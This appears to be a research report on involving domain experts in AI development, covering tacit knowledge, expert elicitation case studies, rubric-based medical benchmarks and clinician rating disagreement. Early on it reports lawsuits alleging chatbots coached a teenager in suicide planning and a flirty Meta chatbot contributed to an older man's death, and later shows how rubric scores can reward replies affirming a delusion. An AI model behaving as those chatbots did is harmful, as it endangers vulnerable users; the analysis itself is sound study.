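Lack of funding may explain more than prejudice why specialists in ageing are rarely asked. Schoenborn, Chae and colleagues (2025) interviewed 49 people for *Perspectives on AI and Novel Technologies Among Older Adults*, including older adults, clinicians, investors and six developers of AI or technology for ageing. One engineer said everybody in the lab would work on ageing if there were more funding for it. Another said people don't necessarily associate geriatrics with innovation. All 15 older people and carers wanted help with everyday activities, such as getting around or washing, whereas the investors talked about drug development and efficiency. Clinicians' priorities were closest to those of the older people, so a company that consulted geriatricians would have learned much of what its future users wanted. With only six developers and five investors,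 the study can illustrate how funding influences the work but can't show how common that influence is.

Lawsuits also direct a company's attention, and many of the prominent ones concern young people. In Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini chatbot, on a school laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide. Horwitz mentions a mother's suit against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. Washenko (2026) reports one more parent's suit in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*. These examples aren't a count of complaints by age, so they can't establish that older people sue less often or that courts treat them differently.

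However, there are reasons to expect fewer complaints about harm to older people. Parents search for a cause when a healthy 14-year-old dies, but when a confused man of 76 falls in the dark, his age and illness seem to explain it. Bue's family might have accepted that explanation if they hadn't opened Messenger. The case became public because Horwitz received an email saying that Meta's AI had killed a relative, according to The New Daily's *How a flirty Meta AI chatbot led to grandfather's death* (2026).

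People also can't complain about an algorithm if they don't know one is involved. Stypinska cites a Norwegian survey in which 74% of respondents over 70 had no awareness of algorithms, compared with 15% of those in their thirties. Linda asked, "It's a what?" when her and Bue's daughter told her that Billie was an AI.

The difference in attention shows up in official documents too. Chu and colleagues searched 146 sets of guidelines on AI ethics and found that 34 mentioned bias against older people. Only 12 did more than list it, often adding just a sentence or two. When OpenAI announced its advisory council on wellbeing in 2025, the members included experts on young people and mental health but no specialist in ageing. The citation in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, for reporting on scams and AI manipulation at Meta, singles out children among the users the company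 exposed to harm.

Research doesn't always favour the young in this way. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews tools that use language models to help people track their emotions. Of about 45 studies, only one tested its tool on people over 60, and only one on adolescents. Most recruited from universities. Teenagers' advantage seems to come much more from the people who speak up for them after something goes wrong than from who takes part in the tests.

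### Products designed with older people

Older people and their families don't necessarily want less of this technology. One older participant told Schoenborn and colleagues that AI could provide some companionship for people who have lost a spouse. Linda objected to the flirting, but she too could see a use for digital companions, since many people her age have depression.

Some teams have built such products with their users. The three projects in which Dharmansyah and colleagues found that older people had a real share in decisions all used language models, so the technology itself does not prevent this. In one, an American team developed a voice assistant with older people involved in every stage, from describing their needs to testing the result. In the other two, researchers in Sweden designed a companion robot with groups of 28 and 34 older people. The reviewers rate the methods of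 all three highly, but the American project had only 17 participants at its largest stage and five at its smallest. The ratings also measure how well the researchers carried out the studies, and are little evidence of whether the products relieved loneliness or kept anyone safe.

A French project brought in specialists as well. Ninety-seven older people took part in three rounds of work on a social robot that uses a language model, and the session leaders combined clinical or gerontological expertise with design skills. Dharmansyah and colleagues list this mix of skills as one of the things that help older people contribute. The participants still only gave opinions and tested the robot, while the design team made the decisions.

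## Why experts' knowledge is hard to draw out

A company that invites a geriatric nurse to advise it still has to find out what she knows. If a developer asks how she recognises delirium, she will probably mention sudden onset, sleepiness and muddled speech, which are already in the guidelines. She may not mention that she once began to worry about a patient because he had stopped complaining about the tea. She may never have noticed that she pays attention to such changes.

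Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but cannot explain how they do it. Polanyi added that the police had a method for helping witnesses who could not describe a face. These witnesses could assemble a fair likeness from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, but they still couldn't say how they matched a nose in the collection to the one they remembered.

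Developers can draw out experts' knowledge by interviewing them, watching them work, giving them cases to judge or asking them to criticise a draft. But developers often know too little about the field to ask useful questions, and usually neither side has authority over the other's time.

D'Agapeyeff, in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, argues that elicitation can be fairly simple or virtually impossible, "depending on the expert and the expertise". D'Agapeyeff had a reason to stress the simple cases, having worked for a company in that field, but the point seems right. A developer could learn the steps of the 4AT delirium test in an afternoon, but learning what makes a nurse decide to use it would take much longer.

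### What the builders of expert systems left out

Developers first met this problem on a large scale with expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules and were especially popular in the 1980s. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised doctors on bacterial infections. To build such a program, a "knowledge engineer", usually a graduate student, worked with a specialist and slowly turned their reasoning into rules.

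The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent a long time observing and interviewing these engineers in several academic laboratories, and published two papers on this fieldwork in 1993. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a paper Roy wrote for an MIT course, summarises her findings. The engineers thought it was obvious what knowledge is. They took it to be something an expert has and a novice lacks, which sits in one person's head, works like a set of formal rules, and holds everywhere. So they interviewed experts, and most systems relied on a single expert to represent a whole field. They did not watch the experts at work to check whether their practice matched their descriptions.

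This approach missed common sense, whatever the expert could not put into words, and knowledge that belonged to a workplace rather than a person. On a hospital ward, for instance, the night staff may know that one patient is always confused at three in the morning and that another never is. No single doctor holds that knowledge, and an interview with the consultant would not reveal it.

Forsythe noticed that the engineers also left things out when they described their own work. She connected these omissions with the engineers' complaint that their systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff". A system would perform well on the cases its rules covered but fail abruptly on a case just outside them. Forsythe argued that this problem, which the engineers considered purely technical, also came from their selective way of gathering knowledge and from assumptions they did not know they were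 making.

Roy puts more of the blame on the tools, arguing that people who build programs that can store only formal rules will come to think of knowledge as formal rules. Roy also points out that other AI researchers of the time had a broader view. Nobody builds a chatbot by writing such rules, so if Roy is right, much of the problem should have disappeared, but developers may have carried their habits over to the new technology if Forsythe is right.

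### From rules to examples

Training on examples gets round part of Polanyi's problem. A psychiatrist who reads two replies to the man with the radio can say which is better without being able to say why, much as the witness could choose a nose. After training on enough of these choices, the model may behave as if it had learned a rule that nobody stated. Expert systems had no comparable way to learn from an expert's judgement.

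But the psychiatrist can choose only between the replies she is shown. If neither reply asks the man how he has been sleeping, her choice won't reveal that she would have asked. The replies are also only text, and some of what she knows is about a patient's face or how long to stay silent. The company also still needs her knowledge in words for its behaviour policy and rubrics. A model can imitate her preferences without anyone at the company understanding them, and then nobody will know which ones matter when the company next changes the model.

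The habits Forsythe described don't depend on rules either. A team can collect ten thousand graded replies from one clinician and treat them as the view of the profession. It can also meet its experts only by video call and never visit a ward or a classroom.

Examples can contain knowledge that experts cannot state, so some developers have hoped to learn from data alone, without the experts. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports a two-year study of one such attempt at a large international organisation. The developers were building a machine-learning system to help select job candidates. They wanted it to learn from data who would make a good employee, independently of the human resources staff who normally made that judgement, but it also had to be useful to those staff.

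The developers alternated between removing the experts' knowledge from the system and putting some of it back. Working closely with the system made both groups think about how they reached their own conclusions. They ended up with a way of hiring that neither group had planned, which combined the system with the judgement of the human resources staff. Van den Broek and colleagues conclude that machine learning and expertise depend on each other.

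The study covers only one organisation, and hiring has no clear right answer, so developers there may need experts more than those working on, say, weather forecasts. Safe conversation with a frightened person also lacks a clear right answer, which makes it closer to hiring. The study also suggests that an early prototype can help draw out experts' knowledge, because experts who struggle to describe good practice may recognise at once what is wrong with a machine's attempt at it.

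### What developers ask and what experts mean

Domain experts and developers have to agree on what a model should do before anyone can collect good examples. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations*, interviewed 16 data scientists and six biomedical scientists about 26 joint projects. In the standard pattern, the biomedical scientists pose a question, the data scientists translate it into one that a computer can answer, and both groups interpret the result. Problems could arise in the translation and whenever the question changed.

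In one project, a biomedical scientist wanted to plan treatment resources for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data scientists turned this into a prediction of how long each patient would live. While they were working out how to define death in the records and handle missing data, the biomedical scientist raised new questions about types of sepsis and how it progresses. One of the data scientists said they were "lost in which model to build".

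Both sides had behaved reasonably. Data scientists prefer prediction because it has a clear outcome and an accepted measure of success. Biomedical scientists more often want to know what they can do for the patient, and they may not learn that from an accurate prediction. One biomedical scientist told Mao and colleagues about often wondering how else a question could have been translated, because the process was so opaque. A chatbot team could make the same substitution by asking psychiatrists which messages indicate psychosis, when their most useful knowledge is about how to reply to those messages.

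The biggest challenge in these projects was that the questions kept changing. Mao and colleagues classified 22 of the 26 projects as setting out to answer a given question, and 13 of those 22 turned at some point to looking for a better question. They regard this as good for science, provided that the team has an agreed way of noticing and discussing the change. Changing questions are harder for a company with a launch date, which will want to write down the expert's requirements once and not revise them.

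In *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021) describe similar trouble at IBM, where a central group of AI developers built models for other departments. One developer spent two to three days on three slides explaining precision (the share of a model's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). The audience understood both ideas better afterwards but still could not connect them with their business.

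A domain expert needs to connect the errors that matter in her field to the numbers developers use to measure them. A geriatrician would probably accept many false alarms about delirium to avoid missing a case, but she can tell the developers this only if she knows which number measures missed cases.

The developer who made the slides also said that the client department was used to fixed rules. Its staff would point to one piece of data and insist that it should always produce a match, and the developers had to explain that the model weighed many factors together. The developers thought the staff misunderstood machine learning, and in that project they may have been right. On safety questions, though, an expert who says "always" may mean it. A geriatrician who insists that sudden confusion always calls for prompt medical assessment knows that most things in medicine are uncertain. If the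 developers respond by explaining probability to her, they will lose one of the few rules she could state plainly.

Experts' explanations also reached the data scientists through strategy consultants, and Piorkowski and colleagues compare the result to a "Game of Telephone". To limit misunderstandings, the teams kept a shared document of what they had learned about the field and went back to the experts to correct it. One team spent about four months studying the data and the business, and checked its conclusions with sales staff, before building its first models.

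All of this comes from four people at one company, all on the developers' side. The experts they found hard to teach might have described the same meetings differently.

### Two projects at a fashion company

Better questions don't help if the expert never comes to the meeting. The fullest account of this problem is *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, 2024), a Stanford working paper based on fieldwork at a multinational fashion company referred to as Weave. One of the researchers joined the company's AI developers as an observer from October 2019 to December 2023. The developers reported directly to the chief operating officer and had no authority over anyone in the departments whose work they were supposed to improve.

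The study compares two projects by the same developers. In both, they began with senior managers and worked down to the people who did the job. They then watched these people as well as interviewing them, unlike Forsythe's engineers, who relied on interviews alone.

The first project, which began in May 2020, was about stock. Each week Weave sent about 5,000 products to some 180 North American shops, and some shops received too much while others ran out. The head of supply chain explained that ten employees called allocators decided what went where. All ten reported to one manager, who emailed to tell them to offer the developers times for interviews, and they did.

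The allocators worked from a forecast of each shop's sales, which they often overrode. When a developer asked one of them how he decided to override it, he replied, "It's a feeling you get after doing this for a while." His reply is an example of what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. But the allocators all worked in much the same way, and all complained that the forecasts were poor. The developers replaced the forecasting method with a neural network and left the allocators' screens unchanged. The new forecasts improved the allocators' decisions in a 2021 trial, and all the allocators had them by early 2022.

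The second project was about staffing. Executives wanted shops to sell more for each dollar of wages, and the developers started with the finance managers who tracked that ratio. The finance managers suspected that some shop managers were bad at drawing up rotas. To check this, the developers had to reach the shop managers. There were about 180 of them, under 36 district managers and a layer of regional managers, and no single person could introduce the developers to them all. The developers chose nine but met only five. At a shop in Los Angeles, they waited in an office for nearly half an hour and then saw only the assistant manager, because the manager was busy changing a window display.

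The managers they did meet disagreed about what a good rota was. Finance managers wanted to hold down wages as a share of sales. District managers wanted staff to be there when customers were. Shop managers cared most about keeping their experienced full-time staff happy, so they always gave those staff the full 40 hours. The company had a spreadsheet that calculated the maximum hours for each shop, but some managers adjusted the figures they entered until it produced the limit they wanted. One manager scheduled 2,116 hours in a week with a limit of 1,814.

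After nearly a year of this, and under pressure to finish, the developers chose the finance managers' version, largely because those managers had been the most involved. They built a tool to help finance set wage targets for each shop. In a trial at 20 shops, it had no effect on sales or costs, and the shop managers seemed to ignore it. Weave abandoned it in November 2023 and began looking for a product to buy.

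Narayanan and colleagues explain the difference by how the work was organised. The allocators alone decided where stock went, and they answered to one manager, whereas three groups who reported to different people had a say in staffing. Allocation was also central to the allocators' work, so they wanted the tool to be good and kept asking the developers about its progress. For shop managers, the weekly rota was a chore to finish between customer complaints and deliveries. The allocators' practice was also uniform enough that a few of them could describe how all ten worked. Shops ranged from two people on duty at a time to more than 70 on the staff list, and what the developers learned in one might be false in another.

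The explanation is persuasive, but two projects cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, because all of them favoured the first project. That project also had fewer people to interview, ten rather than 180, and its task, forecasting sales, suits machine learning unusually well.

The two results are also weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than they seem. Nobody at Weave put the allocator's "feeling" into words. The developers succeeded by improving the forecasts that had made the feeling necessary. In the staffing project, the developers had drawn out quite a lot. They knew that shop managers got round the existing limits and why, and most of them expected the new tool to fail. But they had no one with the authority to decide which group's idea of a good rota the tool should serve. The project therefore failed partly at elicitation and partly at this decision, which more interviews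 could not have settled.

### Clinics, schools and care homes

Of the three examples of professional knowledge that open this report, the advice on delirium most resembles Weave's stock project. Geriatricians are recognised authorities on delirium, it is central to their work, and a national guideline in England sets out a common practice. A developer deciding how a chatbot should answer the daughter's message would have a good idea whom to ask and could expect several geriatricians to give similar answers.

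Homework help is more like the rotas. A class teacher, a head teacher, a parent and an examiner could all claim a say in how much help a pupil should get, and they would want different things. Advice on delusions falls somewhere in between. Psychiatrists are the obvious people to ask, but in the recorded meetings in Rome they sometimes questioned beliefs that should be left alone under the first-aid guidelines. A company that consulted only psychiatrists or only the guidelines might never learn that the two conflict.

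Developers who follow clear lines of authority can also reach the wrong person. At Weave, following the chain of command led them to the people who did the work. In a care home, it would probably lead them to a doctor or the registered nurse, but the person most likely to notice that a resident is not herself today is the care assistant who helps her dress. The assistant's knowledge matters a great deal for delirium, which is defined by a change from a person's usual state. But she has no formal say over the diagnosis, so a developer looking for the responsible expert could easily miss her.

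The condition about uniform practice also needs care. Variation between shops made it hard for Weave's developers to know when they had learned enough, but in teaching the variation is often the knowledge itself. A good teaching assistant gives different pupils different clues, so a team that kept only what all assistants do alike would learn little more than the slogan "hint before answer".

Centrality is probably the hardest condition for a chatbot company to meet, because advising on how a machine should talk to strangers is not central to any psychiatrist's or teacher's job. Weave's executives could have ordered their shop managers to cooperate, since they all worked for the same firm, but a chatbot company has no such power over a hospital's staff. It can secure their time by paying or hiring them, but that doesn't settle whose view counts when they disagree.

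### Why experts hold back

The experts discussed so far were mostly willing to help, though busy. Most of the emergency doctors Leonard and colleagues surveyed were also willing. But an expert may have good reasons to say less than she could, or to stop taking part.

The best evidence concerns time and comes from a two-year study described in MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026). The study examined a US academic medical centre and a US corporate law firm whose staff were helping to develop generative AI tools. The medical centre's staff worked on discharge summaries that patients could understand, and the law firm's staff worked on legal research. The two organisations had similar technology and starting positions. At the law firm, more than 80% of the experts eventually dropped out, and only three firm-wide tools remained in use. The medical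 centre kept its experts, attracted more, and had 141 tools in use.

Testing a tool, comparing results with colleagues and starting again when the model changed all took time. Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg point out in *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here's How to Support Them* that this work came "on top of demanding workloads". The medical centre made it part of people's jobs and counted it towards appraisals and promotion. Many of the lawyers said that this work was not reflected in their reviews or pay. They gradually stopped doing it, though nobody refused to take part, and a manager could easily mistake this for a lack of interest in AI.

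The medical centre also provided workshops, technical staff and shared standards for judging the tools, so recognition may not fully explain the result. These experts were salaried employees working on tools for their own organisation. An outside clinician who advises a chatbot company unpaid in the evenings has even less reason to persist.

Experts who think that developers are trying to write down what they know may withhold some of it to protect their jobs. People usually expect this fear of replacement, and Narayanan and colleagues cite research that supports it, including Forsythe's fieldwork. But the allocators at Weave helped eagerly, although the tool targeted the core of their work. One of them joked that if the forecasts were perfect, "you wouldn't need us anymore". By the end of 2023, with the new forecasts in place, Weave employed about half as many allocators as before, apparently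 because executives had decided that the work needed fewer people.

We therefore can't infer much from the allocators' openness about what experts will do once they have seen how such projects can end. A teacher who hears this story has a reason to be careful about what she explains to a company that sells AI tutors. The company could promise that it has no plans to replace her, but her school would make that decision.

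Evidence about ownership is more indirect. A data scientist told Mao and colleagues that the team didn't like to share data or analyses before publication because others might not acknowledge the work. In large scientific competitions, only the winning teams could help write the resulting papers. These data scientists were guarding their work from rivals, but a psychologist who has spent years collecting difficult cases is in much the same position. Once she has turned the cases into test conversations, the company can use them for every later model, and she may get neither credit nor a say in how it uses them.

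Confidentiality restricts even people who want to talk. Piorkowski and colleagues, most of whom worked for IBM, could interview only IBM staff because the projects were private, and they had to leave out one data scientist's documents. A psychiatrist who signs a confidentiality agreement with an AI company may be unable to ask a colleague for a second opinion on a worrying reply, as she normally would with a hard case. She also owes confidentiality to her patients. The cases that taught her the most may be the ones she is least free to describe in recognisable detail, and removing those details may also remove what made the cases instructive.

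Fear of professional liability could plausibly make experts hold back, but there is hardly any evidence that it does. A clinician who writes a model reply for a suicidal user might reasonably wonder who will be held responsible if the user dies. She has never met the user, cannot follow up, and does not control what the model finally says. The safest reply for her to write is a recommendation to see a doctor, which nobody could criticise but which the company could have written without her. The studies at Weave and IBM report nobody holding back for this reason, but they concerned shop stocking and business forecasting, where a mistake is unlikely to bring a professional before a disciplinary board. Mao and colleagues interviewed people working on cancer and sepsis and do not report it either, but most of those people were data scientists, who had no medical licence to lose.

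## How expert judgement becomes training data and scores

Even after an expert has agreed to help and put part of what she knows into words, developers can't yet train a model on it. Somebody has to convert her judgement into examples for training or grades for testing. This usually takes several steps, each of which can seem sensible to the people taking it.

### A teaching chatbot, step by step

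*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, by Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, describes these steps in detail at one university. For the study, a researcher spent the summer of 2025 inside a three-person team building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises lecturers on their teaching. The project's domain experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, who normally give this advice in private meetings.

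The developers first wanted to record real consultations, which took place every day. Recording would have required the lecturers' consent, and because lecturers sometimes bring problems that could damage their careers, it might have kept them away or made them guarded. The developers had good reasons to drop the idea, but they lost their only chance to see how consultants deal with someone who really needs help.

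They then staged and recorded some consultations with four participants. The transcripts were full of false starts and short answers, which someone would have had to edit out. The team's software engineer said that these fillers "aren't useful". That may be true for a chatbot that writes in paragraphs, but in a real meeting, a consultant who says only "And then?" may be giving a lecturer time to get to the actual problem. An edited transcript would probably leave that out.

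In the third attempt, a language model played a lecturer with a problem, and the consultants typed their advice to it. Eighteen experts did this in their own time for an hourly fee and produced more than 130 dialogues. The simulated lecturer kept raising similar problems. One consultant could manage only two or three conversations at a sitting and looked for the more interesting ones, so boredom influenced what the data covered. The same consultant spoke of giving "all my tips and tricks" to a project intended to take over the job. Experts noted that short typed replies left out much of the reasoning behind their advice.

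Most of the experts doubted that a chatbot could do all of their work, and they agreed to help partly because they trusted the university. They would have been less comfortable helping a business, so a commercial team might find it harder to collect even this much.

The developers judged the dialogues good enough for testing, but too few and too alike for fine-tuning, so they generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on the real ones. Nobody had time to evaluate these directly, and the developers looked only at the replies of the model they had trained on them. A language model can easily copy an expert's tone and the order in which she does things, but it is harder to tell whether it has copied her judgement. A consultant who read fifty of the synthetic dialogues might have found confident advice that no colleague would give.

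The developers also needed a rubric for their model judge. They drafted one from online guides to good practice and found it too generic. The project manager guessed that it was a six out of ten and could become a nine with experts' help. The team then held three 90-minute workshops with two experts each, a total of nine hours of expert time. The experts had to assess criteria that one model would use to assess another. "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing," one said. When the judge's scores differed from their own, the experts tried to correct the rubric's wording, but they couldn't rerun the judge to see if the correction had worked. They ended up making mostly small edits.

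Experts then tried grading the chatbot with the finished rubric. They had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This was so tedious that the developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would grade. The developers also adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones, and used the judge to compare InstructAI with a standard GPT model. The technical lead found that the judge's scores could still change when someone added to the instructions.

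This comparison influenced which criteria the team considered important. The technical lead said, "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important." Dropping such a criterion is reasonable when the aim is to tell two models apart, but it is a poor way to choose safety criteria. A chatbot might protect lecturers' confidences in every test for months and then stop after an update, and a team that had dropped the criterion wouldn't notice.

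Szymanski and colleagues studied one small team and did not test whether more expert time would have produced a better chatbot. But conditions were fairly favourable, since the developers wanted the experts' help, paid for it and belonged to the same university. Even so, people and software with no training in the field ended up doing most of the grading.

### Experts as data collectors

*The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) describes a harsher version of the same process. It draws on 68 interviews with developers building AI for places with few resources, where the experts included farmers and radiologists. The developers treated these experts as data collectors and gave them standardised, repeatable tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts' work habits, saw the experts as lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and tried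 to improve the data by disciplining them.

A farmer who photographs two hundred diseased leaves to a fixed specification uses very little of what he knows. He may know that the disease returns to one field after every wet spring, or that the leaves worth photographing are the ones that still look healthy, but the task gives him nowhere to record this. If his photographs are blurred, a developer who has never visited the farm puts it down to carelessness.

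Blaming the expert makes this deskilling hard to correct, because developers then try to make experts more disciplined, when the task itself may need to change. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed only developers, so their study is stronger evidence of how developers think about experts than of how the experts worked. They want developers to involve experts in creating both the datasets and the models.

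The developers of InstructAI showed no such contempt, yet their experts spent hours typing replies to a repetitive simulator, so deskilling doesn't depend on bad attitudes. Fine-tuning requires many similar examples, and the simplest way to get them is to have each expert repeat the same task. Díaz and Smith note that taking part in machine-learning projects can become extractive, particularly when the main goal is a performance score.

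### How a rubric becomes a score

In medicine, the best-known conversion is HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 for each. Each criterion describes something that a reply should contain or avoid, and is worth up to 10 points in either direction. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acts as the model judge and decides whether the reply meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation for a single conversation:

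score = (positive points earned − penalty points) ÷ (all positive points available)

A model's overall score is the average across all conversations, and a negative average counts as zero.

A rubric preserves far more of a doctor's knowledge than a thumbs-up. If a user says her mother has been confused since Tuesday, a geriatrician could award the AI's response 8 points for asking how quickly the confusion began and 10 for advising prompt medical assessment, and deduct 9 for discussing dementia without mentioning delirium. A developer who had never heard of delirium could see from these criteria what matters in a response.

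Adding up rubric points can hide a serious error. Suppose a psychiatrist writes a 40-point rubric for replies to a man who hears his neighbours through the radio. One long, warm reply asks how he is sleeping, suggests ways to calm down, recommends a doctor and gives a crisis line, which earns 34 points. But it also agrees that the neighbours are probably sending him messages, which loses 8 points. The reply scores 26 out of 40, or 65%.

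A second, brief reply acknowledges that this must be frightening, takes no position on the messages, asks whether he is safe and suggests seeing a doctor. It earns 24 points, or 60%, with no penalty. The first reply, which affirms the delusion, therefore scores higher. Even deducting 10 points from it, the most that HealthBench allows for one criterion, would only have produced a tie. A company that trained a model on such scores would get more replies like the first.

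Rubric writers can prevent this by penalising serious failures heavily. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, a reply gains 6 points for meeting one of the safety criteria and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for a formatting fault. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well models summarise clinical research, deducts 6 points for an invented citation, out of the 10 to 12 a reply can earn. Deducting half the available points would leave the warm reply to the man with the radio at 35%. The weights matter as much as the criteria, and someone with clinical knowledge has to set them.

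Long replies also have an advantage, because they have room for more of the listed points. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a medical model, says that the base model lost marks on HealthBench mainly through omissions and much less through penalties. Clinicians write shorter replies. The specialists who answered the questions in *WHBench* averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for a typical model.

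This difference may partly explain reports that models outscore doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that two models beat physicians on HealthBench by April 2025. A year later, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported the same for GPT-5.4 on a successor, HealthBench Professional, even though the doctors had unlimited time and internet access. The newer test covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership.

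HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a reply loses nearly 3 percentage points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. In the invented example, the safe reply would score higher if it had 2,000 characters and the warm one had more than about 3,700. But the warm reply would lose because of its length, so a shorter reply that affirmed the delusion could still score well.

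### OpenAI's mental-health update

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians. The headline figure was a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI published several other measurements at the same time, which the table compares.

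| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies to hard conversations, as clinicians rated them, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
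| Compliant replies in automated tests, previous GPT-5 and new version | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The estimates for real use measure compliance with OpenAI's "taxonomies", its detailed guides to good and bad replies. Outside experts reviewed these guides, but OpenAI decided what went into them. The clinicians' ratings show a smaller improvement. They are relative to a different older model and cover unusually hard conversations, so both sets of figures can be right. But the clinicians' ratings are better evidence of clinical quality, because they come from psychiatrists and psychologists who read more than 1,800 replies.

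The biggest jump, from 27% to 92%, was measured by automated grading. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives nearly identical scores, explains that models checked each reply for anything OpenAI's policy disallows, and that staff built the tests around cases that existing models were not yet handling well. The old model's low score is therefore partly due to how OpenAI chose the cases. A reply can also contain nothing the policy disallows and still depart from clinical advice, as OpenAI's sample reply about aircraft stealing thoughts does.

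The shares of users in the table are small, but they represent many people because ChatGPT is so widely used. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) converts the figure for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent into roughly 1.2 million people a week. On the same basis, about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that these are early estimates and that such conversations are hard to count. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more people who don't have it than people who do.

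### When clinicians disagree

OpenAI also reported that its clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. That sounds like solid inter-rater agreement, but two people who accept most replies will often agree by luck. Suppose, as another illustration, that two psychiatrists read the same 200 replies and each accept 80% of them. If both accepted replies at random, they would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, and so agree on 68%. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

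kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two psychiatrists agree on 75% of the replies, kappa is 0.07 ÷ 0.32, or only about 0.22. They both accept 135 replies, both reject 15 and split on the other 50. Each rejects 40 in total, so a company that relied on one of them to catch dangerous replies would miss 25 of the 40 that the other would have caught.

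Kappa depends heavily on what share of replies the raters accept. If each rater accepted only half, the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.5. OpenAI described its clinicians' reliability as "fair" but did not publish their acceptance rate with the agreement figures, so readers can't calculate kappa.

More is known about HealthBench, because OpenAI released the individual grades. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and judged the criterion met 77% of the time. The arithmetic above gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, but this figure is rough because some criteria are much easier to meet than others.

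Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians could not explain the disagreement. Most of the remaining variation was specific to the case. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed about those in between. They were more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation.

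Psychiatrists grading chatbots on mental health can disagree much more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm, using five-point scales. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together. Even so, only 9% to 30% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's ratings reflected real differences between the replies, depending on the quality being rated. Researchers usually want at least 40%. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thinking, and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

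Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had understood the scales but held different views of good care. They differed most clearly on boundaries, meaning how well a reply makes clear what an AI can't do. One psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two ratings gives a 3, so a model trained on the average learns a standard that neither psychiatrist thinks is right.

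The third psychiatrist worried that a reply could be safe but so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. All three positions are defensible, so Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would end the disagreement and suspect it might only teach raters to conform. They suggest recording each rater's clinical approach alongside the rating, and treating strong disagreement as a sign that a case needs human review.

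The study had only three raters, and its statistics often overstate how much they disagreed. Most of the replies were decent, with average ratings from 3.6 to 4.2 out of 5, and individual ratings typically differed from the average by about half a point. When replies are similar in quality, even small differences between raters outweigh the differences between replies. The raters did conflict over boundaries, but some of the other low agreement figures may reflect replies that were hard to tell apart.

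Bentley and colleagues found much higher agreement among clinicians using VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six experienced clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study was 0.15 overall on a version of the same measure. A model judge using the VERA-MH rubric agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81.

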